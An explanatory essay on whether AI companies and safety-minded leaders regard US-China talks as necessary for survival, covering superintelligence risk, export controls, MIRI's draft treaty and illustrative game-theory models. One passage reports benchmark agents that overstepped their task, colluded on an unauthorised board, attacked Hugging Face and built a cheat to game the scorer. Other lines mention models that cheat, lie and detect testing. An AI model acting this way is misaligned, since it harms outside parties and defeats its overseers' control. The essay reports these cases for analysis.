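# Do AI companies and their safety-focused leaders see talks with China as necessary for survival?

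## What would it mean to call talks with China necessary for survival?

The United States and China are the two main centres of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their governments have discussed its dangers on and off since 2023, with small results so far. Some researchers and campaigners believe humanity cannot survive far more capable AI unless the two countries agree to limit it. Several of the American companies that build the most capable AI share much of this fear, but some of their leaders also worry that China, which is behind, would use an agreement to catch up. Whether those leaders think talks with China are necessary for survival depends a good deal on what "talks" and "necessary" mean, and people use both words loosely.

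### The vocabulary

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, similarly defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" more loosely, to mean roughly AI in general, so an official text that contains the phrase may not be about superintelligence.

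The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so the boundary moves as models improve. That definition works for describing the field, but a treaty would probably need one that changes less often.

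Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls it the most important ingredient of a frontier model and says democracies have a substantial advantage in it. Export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, are meant to preserve that advantage. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer who is short of chips copy part of the stronger model's ability with less compute. Export controls and distillation both affect the American lead, the number of months by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones.

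Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build more capable AI systems, so each advance may speed up the next. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks this has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's growing part in building its successors. He proposes pacing, in which companies deliberately slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, rather than stopping it as a pause would.

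Loss of control is the least consistently defined of these terms. In general it means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording because it excludes minor cases. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that, in the broadest usage, a chatbot that gets around one of its own safeguards counts as a loss of control. The same paper describes a scale from Apollo Research with three bands: "deviation", which does harm below the level of a national emergency; "bounded" loss of control, which is severe and difficult, but not impossible, to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. Even permanent loss of control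 need not mean extinction. It could also leave people alive but without influence over their own future, which complicates claims about "survival".

### Builders who warn, and people who want it not built

"Safety-focused" describes firms that build frontier AI while warning the public about it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the clearest case. According to the Los Angeles Times, its founders started it because they were concerned that other AI companies were failing to take safety seriously. Amodei calls the company's position a middle way. He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. China is therefore part of Anthropic's stated reason for existing, apart from any question of talks.

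Others share the fear but reject the middle way. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly favoured building it. The signatories include the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 names soon afterwards. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says it is not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. The one-sentence statement does not mention China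 or address whether a prohibition in one country would be worth having.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Two events drew attention to the subject beyond specialist circles. The first was Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations to let them find and fix such flaws before attackers found them.

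On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Wall Street banks, summoned to make sure the banks were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Nine days later, the model was a topic at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) found far more questions than answers.

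A company's account of its own product calls for some caution, but the British government's AI Security Institute has also tested Mythos. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

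In May the Los Angeles Times reported that worry about Mythos, shared by the United States and China, had prompted quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel for AI ahead of President Trump's visit to China. In its April announcement, Anthropic had written that the new capabilities were one more reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead". The United States could pursue both aims, though the first favors cooperation with China and the second favors competition.

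The second event was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) had to break into a practice program and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work in isolation, but some of the tasks mistakenly had no solution. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found one another in the process. Several days later, hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face.

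OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed more at learning how the automated scorer worked than at stealing answers. The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but went ahead anyway. Some risked their own task in experiments to gather information for the group.

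According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. They spent the following days trying to get it past a check on their methods, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never installed one.

The figures are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. On Apollo Research's scale the incident looks like a deviation, because it did harm and then ended. It frightened people because it resembled something worse. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called it "a major warning shot". Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12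 months a more capable swarm, as badly misaligned as this one, could take over the entire internet. He gave no calculation for this forecast in that passage.

In September Amodei published his call for pacing, and within a day leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because none wants to slow down without assurance that the others will not take advantage. The same reasoning applies to countries, so the discussion of slowing down turned almost at once to China.

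### Three claims about talks

The most modest claim is that talks are useful. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made it in April when he called it essential that American and Chinese researchers "are actually talking", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. "Essential" is a strong word, but he did not say in that remark that human survival depends on such talks.

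A stronger claim is that a lasting slowdown requires talks. Alex Capri, who lectures on trade and technology at the National University of Singapore, argues in an essay quoted by CBS News that both countries would be safer with restraint, but each accelerates because it fears falling victim to the other. If he is right, one country can slow down alone only for as long as it can tolerate falling behind.

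The strongest claim is that human survival depends on talks. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, comes close to it when she says of the quarrel between the two governments that "it's gonna drive us off a cliff". But she is warning about where distrust leads, which leaves open whether something other than an agreement could prevent disaster. The claim about a slowdown leads to the claim about survival only if one also assumes that without a lasting slowdown somebody will build superintelligence before anybody can control it, and that the outcome would be fatal. Many people who worry about AI doubt at least one of these assumptions.

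A person can therefore favour talks without believing that survival depends on them. They might, for example, expect success from what Matt Sheehan, also of the Carnegie Endowment, calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Amodei's pacing plan is also compatible with this view. It includes coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", and he believes that even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

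Executives also use the language of survival without mentioning talks. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in early 2025, Amodei wrote that they made export controls "even more existentially important", a line that Schneider quoted at the start of an interview with him. An executive can believe that the stakes are existential and that China is central to them, and conclude that denying China chips is the urgent task.

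### Four things "talks" can mean

The easiest arrangement is an incident channel, a direct line on which the two governments can warn each other of serious events involving AI. Neither government would have to give up any capability to use it. American officials were exploring such a channel before the May summit. If the agents in the July incident had broken into a Chinese platform, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an attack by the American government, and a call could have mattered a great deal.

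Exchanging testing practices would require more, with each country telling the other how it checks models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it has found to work. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, told CBS News that shared cybersecurity practices and low-level technical talks between the governments were achievable, though she doubted that a coordinated slowdown was the right way to engage the Chinese side. A good test of hacking skill, like the British one, is also a fairly detailed description of how to attack a network, so officials would have to decide how much of it to show a rival.

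A rule against a particular use of AI leaves other uses unrestricted. In November 2024, for example, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That removes one route to disaster but doesn't affect how quickly anyone builds more capable models or whether people could control them.

The hardest arrangement is a verified limit on how fast AI is developed, meaning one that lets each party check that the other is keeping the agreement. Without verification, a government that complied would be trusting a competitor with its security. The claim that talks are necessary for survival is about this arrangement, since the others would leave the pace of development largely unchanged. An executive who asks for an incident channel has therefore not endorsed that claim. A verified limit also attracts the most suspicion. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's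 national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap".

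## Why do some who fear superintelligence say humanity depends on an agreement with China?

The claim that survival depends on a verified limit comes from an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence that nobody controls endangers everyone, whoever builds it.
2. Nobody yet knows how to control one reliably.
3. If one country stops, another close behind it will go on.
4. Therefore only an agreement that includes both leading countries, the United States and China, removes the danger.

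The case for an agreement can be made without certainty that superintelligence would be fatal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable, because the nuclear industry, for example, guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely.

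The argument has a gap, because a credible threat might make the second country stop without an agreement. Two countries could also agree and still leave the danger in place, because a third might continue. Scher and colleagues accept this last point, and consider an agreement with China necessary but not sufficient. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

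### What its advocates say about China

The best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superhuman AI since before any of today's AI companies existed. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists the book's explicit premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely have a goal whose pursuit destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this is doomed. According to a review in Astral Codex Ten, they propose an immediate ban on all AI capabilities research, to be lifted only in the distant future.

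If superintelligence would kill everyone, as they fear, it does not matter which country builds it. Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that if data centres were legal only in Iceland, they could still produce the system that kills everybody. He also thinks partial measures would achieve almost nothing, because closing 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the victims.

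Some who fear superintelligence see China mainly as a partner in enforcing a ban. If North Korea built a secret data centre, Yudkowsky imagines telling it that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shut the site down. He cites the Cold War as a precedent, because the Americans and Soviets cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons despite hating each other. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no country would refuse if its leaders understood the threat, because those leaders do not want to die either.

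That is a prediction about what Chinese leaders would do once persuaded. MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects public statements which suggest that some of them are partly persuaded. In 2025, for example, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of "reckless competition among countries", and in 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations wanted mankind to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". These statements express real concern, but no official in the memo offers to stop developing frontier models.

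Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, have turned the argument into a draft treaty. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council and would lead a coalition that would eventually include most of the world. The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. It would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would prohibit training it again from scratch.

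The draft also forbids anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than most hobbyists could afford. Even at full speed, they would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Inspectors would check how larger clusters were used.

More controversially, the draft agreement restricts research, because better algorithms would weaken its limits on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would match one of today's 10^24 runs after a little more than four years, making the limits largely ineffective, and the halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement gives up the American lead and could leak sensitive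 information, and that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign. They therefore propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

They also do not want the two countries to build superintelligence together. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that countries working together would be no better at building it safely than one country alone, just as an international team of alchemists is no better at turning lead into gold than a single alchemist.

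Other campaigners are closer to this position than their slogans suggest. The protest group PauseAI primarily wants an international pause, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes it as saying the treaty "also needs to be signed by China". In Hong Kong, an editorial in The Standard made nearly the whole argument before the September 2026 meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. It said that no nation can survive an uncontrollable superintelligence, so regulation by one country is "inherently insufficient" and the two leaders should reach a binding agreement.

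The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is vaguer and does not mention China. thezvi reports that in the organisers' polling 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Chinese signatories including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Yao also helps to lead China's AI safety institute, according to MIRI, so he has some standing with the authorities, but the statement does not commit any government to anything.

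### What Coxon and Hubinger added

The argument reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post got more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

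Coxon's thread does not mention China, so it does not place him among those who say that survival depends on it. According to a Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he is optimistic about coordination because he thinks warnings like the Hugging Face attack have made pacing deals between American companies more feasible. He is less hopeful about preventing a global race, which might require sacrifices such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (English wording from Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). He does not say which governments would have to agree to such a ban.

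When Coxon brought up China in his interview with Axios, he complained of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of China", which can help people justify pushing ahead. He accepts that the danger is grave and seems to think the remedy must be global, but he distrusts how companies use the third premise, that somebody else will keep going if they stop.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that he agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* rightly cautions that this is one person's estimate about something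 unprecedented, and that some serious researchers put the figure at effectively zero.

Hubinger's reply strongly supports the second premise because his job is to solve the problem. It contains nothing about China or a treaty. Someone who accepts his estimate could conclude that the two governments must negotiate, that Anthropic should stop, or that it should hire more people like Hubinger.

### Which premise the opponents reject

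President Trump rejects the first premise. According to Business Today, he has called the fears a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI wins", which assumes that the winner will control what it has built. Neil Chilson also doubts that superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), his review of the book for *Reason*, he says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that the book offers thought experiments instead. A reviewer for Lawfare is milder and considers the thesis unproven.

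Other critics dispute the third premise. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed who sits on the board of a political committee that campaigns for AI regulation, shares the fear of AI but thinks American companies use China as an excuse. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and adds that they advance largely by distilling American models. He concludes that "If we slow down, they are likely to slow down". In CFR's interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the idea that China would carry on and win "complete BS".

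Hyams's and Scher's claims are partly about different things, though they seem to contradict each other flatly. Six months is an estimate of how long a Chinese company would need to reach the point where the Americans had stopped, not of how fast it would progress afterwards, with no stronger model to learn from. If Hyams is right about distillation, that later progress could be much slower, and an American pause would gain more than six months. But it would still be only a delay, so his objection weakens the third premise without quite refuting it.

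David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, disputes the conclusion instead. He argues that if the unreleased models are dangerous, the companies should slow down themselves rather than ask for government intervention, Business Today reports. That could work if the danger were confined to a few American firms, but it does not address what a Chinese company would do next.

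### An illustrative game between two countries

Even if all three premises are true, talks might be enough by themselves, useless without enforcement, or unnecessary because each country would hold back anyway. A simple game-theory model can distinguish these possibilities, using illustrative numbers rather than measured ones.

Two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one races alone and keeps control of what it builds, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If both race without a catastrophe, their gains and losses cancel and each gets 0. If there is a catastrophe, both get −90, even if one held back.

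The expected result is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The first column lists the chance of catastrophe if one country races, followed by the chance if both do.

| Risk: one races / both race | Race while the other holds back | Hold back while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 25% | 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 90 = −10 | 0.80 × (−10) − 0.20 × 90 = −26 | 0.75 × 0 − 0.25 × 90 = −22.5 |
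| 5% / 8% | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 | 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 90 = −14 | 0.92 × 0 − 0.08 × 90 = −7.2 |
| 20% / 35% | 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 90 = −10 | 0.80 × (−10) − 0.20 × 90 = −26 | 0.65 × 0 − 0.35 × 90 = −31.5 |

Suppose the risks are 20% and 25%. If a government expects the other to hold back, it should hold back too, since 0 is better than −10. If it expects the other to race, it should race, since −22.5 is better than −26. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each government believes the other will do. Talks matter a great deal here because each government lacks assurance that the other will hold back.

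The assurance need not be very strong, either. If q is the probability that the other country holds back, restraint has an expected value of −26(1 − q) and racing has −10q − 22.5(1 − q). The two are equal when q is about 0.26, so a government that thought the other had even a one-in-three chance of holding back should hold back itself. A writer for AI Impacts questions the heads of AI companies who say they are in this position. If they want a mutual pause and need China's leader to join, the writer asks, "what exactly is the problem there?" The writer also asks whether any of them can contact him.

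With risks of 5% and 8%, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether the other holds back (5 against 0) or races (−7.2 against −14), so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Promises don't solve this, because each side would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own. An agreement would need a penalty worth more than 5 to make cheating on a compliant partner unprofitable. Yudkowsky and Soares concede something similar on the If Anyone Builds It website, where they say some state might be reckless enough to try building AI if it had a 95% chance of bringing its creator wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

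If the risk is 20% when one country races and 35% when both do, each country does better to hold back whatever the other does. Holding back yields 0 rather than −10 if the other country also holds back, and −26 rather than −31.5 if the other races. A government that believed these figures would not need talks to justify stopping, because of the danger a second racer adds. When one country racing carries a 20% risk, the second should stay out only if joining would add at least about nine percentage points.

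Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is close to certain even if only one country races, so their view belongs with the first case. Suppose the risk is 95% whether one country races or both do. If the other country races, holding back gets −86 and joining the race gets −85.5, because one country's restraint does not reduce the risk. If both hold back, each gets 0. A government with these beliefs should hold back if it saw even a 1% chance that the other would do the same. This helps explain why they are confident that any country that understood the threat would sign. It also means that their plan consists mostly of persuading governments that the threat is real, with comparatively little bargaining.

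The argument from a 10% risk is weaker. At 10%, racing alone has an expected value of 0, the same as mutual restraint, so a government could choose either. But that result depends on scoring catastrophe at −90. If a government scored it at −990, racing alone would be worse than restraint once the risk passed 1%. Two officials could agree on Hubinger's estimate and still disagree about a treaty, because one of them thinks losing to the rival would be nearly as bad as extinction.

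### When the two governments see different risks

Washington and Beijing may well hold different estimates. Suppose a worried government's estimates are 20% and 25%, and a confident one's are 5% and 8%. The confident government races whatever its rival does. If the worried government knows this, it expects −26 from holding back and −22.5 from racing, so it races too. Reassuring the confident government about its rival's intentions would change nothing, because it isn't racing out of fear of its rival.

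Two kinds of talks could still help. One is negotiation over an enforceable limit. Both governments should want a limit, because even the confident government, by its own figures, does better with mutual restraint (0) than with a mutual race (−7.2). The other is an exchange of evidence about the danger. If test results convinced the confident government that racing alone carries a risk of more than 10%, it would no longer want to race while the other country held back, and assurances of restraint would begin to matter. So even modest technical talks might help bring about a later limit.

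If the worried government put the chance of catastrophe at 20% with one side racing and 35% with both, it would hold back whatever the other did. The confident government would race and expect to win. The worried government would then lose the race and, by its own estimate, still face a 20% chance of catastrophe. That possibility gives each side a reason to exaggerate its fear in the hope that the other will stop, so official expressions of concern are weaker evidence than they seem.

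Unlike the players in the game, real governments choose repeatedly, so they can respond to cheating if they detect it, and they also have to worry about other countries.

### Could the threat of sabotage replace an agreement?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative to an agreement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state which saw a rival about to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. Each state knows this, so it has a reason not to seek dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If this deterrence holds, the second country might stop without an agreement.

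In the game, sabotage would act as the missing penalty, but only if it left a racer worse off than not racing. With a 5% risk, a lone racer expects to gain 5. If successful sabotage only put the racer back at 0, the racer would lose nothing by trying and should keep trying. If the racer lost 5 each time it was sabotaged, sabotage would have to succeed more than half the time to deter it.

China plausibly has a motive for sabotage. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares an American superintelligence to a device that could have shot down every Soviet missile. The post argues that Beijing would feel driven to extreme measures to prevent a superintelligence that might cripple China's ability to retaliate. But it predicts that this would end in nuclear war, which is a reason not to rely on the threat of sabotage.

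It is also hard to know when to act. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, and that governments may eventually build secret facilities. A saboteur may be too late after waiting for clear proof, but may start a war over an ordinary product by acting early. And if the two countries advance at a similar pace, neither may ever see the sudden bid for dominance that is supposed to trigger the attack.

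The two approaches overlap. Scher and colleagues also allow members of their coalition to disrupt a project by force as a last resort, but they add an agreed limit and a way of seeing who has crossed it. Yudkowsky insists that any threat of force be stated plainly in advance, and cites a historical view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic warnings for conciliation. Deterrence may make a signed limit less necessary, but it still requires the two governments to tell each other clearly what they would attack and why.

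### Could good engineering make the risk small enough?

The other rival view is that superintelligence is an engineering problem and engineers will solve it. If they reduced the risk to 1% when one country races and 2% when both do, a country racing alone would gain 9, and each would lose only 1.8 if both raced. An agreement would still be slightly better for both countries, but it would not be necessary for survival.

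The most developed version of this hope is that AI systems will do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues note that a since-disbanded OpenAI team had this goal and that it is a key focus of Anthropic's alignment scientists. They grant that it might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now. But they object that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to trust. They also doubt the progress so far because, despite developers' best efforts, users can still get today's models to ignore their safeguards, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie about it.

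People disagree about how much failures in present systems reveal about future ones. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that those who predict disaster offer no standard argument to respond to and, as the title suggests, no claim that evidence could disprove. A forum reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answers that the decisive test may be impossible to run. The most advanced models can probably tell when someone is testing them, and a model that does not believe it can escape or take over may not bother to try, so good behaviour in the laboratory would prove little. This is a fair description of the difficulty, but it helps neither side much, since the same tests cannot show that a system is deadly either.

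Hubinger's admission is a reason not to be confident in engineering now, although it doesn't show that the problem is insoluble. Even if Anthropic found a reliable method tomorrow, it would make only the systems built with it safer, and on the first premise a careless developer anywhere endangers everyone. American safety would still depend on whether Chinese developers adopted the method, and somebody would have to decide how much of it to show them.

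## Why do safety-focused firms fear that Beijing would use talks or a slowdown to catch up?

A country that is behind has more to gain from a slowdown than the country in front. It catches up if the leader slows alone, or if both promise to slow and it cheats. Even if both keep their promises, the leader's advantage stops growing, and the follower can spend the time on something the agreement doesn't cover, such as building chip factories. Keeping those promises would make both countries safer, but it would also improve the follower's position relative to the leader.

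However, a limit on AI would keep China in second place for as long as both countries honoured it, and a Chinese government that hopes to lead might find that hard to accept. Beijing may have less reason to sign an agreement than the firms suppose, and more reason to cheat if it did.

### Anthropic's case for a lead

Anthropic's leaders argued for an American lead well before they proposed a slowdown. When DeepSeek's cheap R1 model rivalled some of the best American ones in January 2025, many people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had done roughly what anyone should have expected.

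Amodei starts by arguing that a model's performance rises steadily with spending on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He also guesses that the cost of reaching any given level falls about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. A year's normal progress would explain a fourfold saving, and Amodei allows another factor of two because V3 was the weaker model, so even a cost eight times lower would have been on trend.

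Amodei argues that companies spend the savings from efficiency gains on smarter models, so demand for chips keeps growing. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both countries, and China might then pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies might take "a commanding and long-lasting lead". Amodei thinks only well-enforced export controls can keep the chips out of China's hands. The essay does not discuss negotiations, but its reasoning counts against any deal that would give China more chips.

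Anthropic's two-scenario paper *2028* does discuss talks. Anthropic published it on 14 May 2026, the month of President Trump's visit to China. It cites a forecast that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce only 4% as much computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the American advantage at about 16 to 1 already. Tighter restrictions should increase the ratio, so the two estimates probably count different things.

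In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, the United States has tightened its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and extending their lead. When an American company makes a major advance that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing. In the other scenario, loopholes in the controls stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese hackers use those models to attack American infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

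To reach the preferred scenario, Anthropic recommends that the United States:

- close the loopholes through which Chinese companies obtain chips, chipmaking equipment and the use of foreign data centres;
- restrict their access to American models and punish distillation;
- promote the export of American AI.

None of these is a proposal for talks, though the paper supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts "when possible" and argues that it is most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. It also argues that a close race makes everybody less careful, because companies rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. It presents Chinese developers as already less careful, reporting that only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests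 when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, while American models complied with 8%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in its recommendations, which would hamper some of its cheapest competitors and help American companies sell abroad. The paper also leaves out the outcomes that matter most to Yudkowsky and his allies. Neither of its scenarios includes an American company losing control of its own model or the two countries agreeing on a pace for AI development.

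### Five ways to catch up

China's simplest option would be to continue at full speed while American companies slow down. In his 2026 essay on pacing, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead if the Americans slow by more than their lead. This forecast is untested, because the American companies have never slowed down together for long. It also depends on whether Chinese companies could keep up their present pace without a fast-moving leader to follow.

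Beijing could also ask for chips in return for an agreement. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying export-controlled American chips "huge, really huge", which is good evidence of a motive. But Anthropic's paper gives no example of Chinese officials demanding chips in return for cooperation on safety, so this part of the fear is conjecture about how Beijing would bargain.

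Copying is much better documented. Anthropic says Chinese developers create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, and that OpenAI, Google and an industry body have condemned the practice. It also cites an article in a state-owned Chinese outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's developers depend, and a former researcher at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who described it as a shortcut. But most of the accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that several Chinese companies dispute the charge. Amodei took no position on it in his DeepSeek essay.

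How much copying contributes is harder to establish. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the word "drafting" instead, after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind another. A company a few months behind can learn from the leader's outputs, but it can also reuse methods the leader has already proved, buy similar training data for less, read blog posts or hear ideas at parties. It could also steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which would immediately erase the lead that model gave its developer. Yet most of this goes on without any talks. An agreement would make it worse mainly if the Americans relaxed their defences as a gesture of goodwill, or if a slower pace gave spies and copyists more time with each model.

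A hidden programme would be a more direct violation. The evidence for this risk is that Chinese companies have obtained computing power they were not supposed to have. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and American officials and news reports say DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on controlled chips in South-East Asia, which American law permits because it covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

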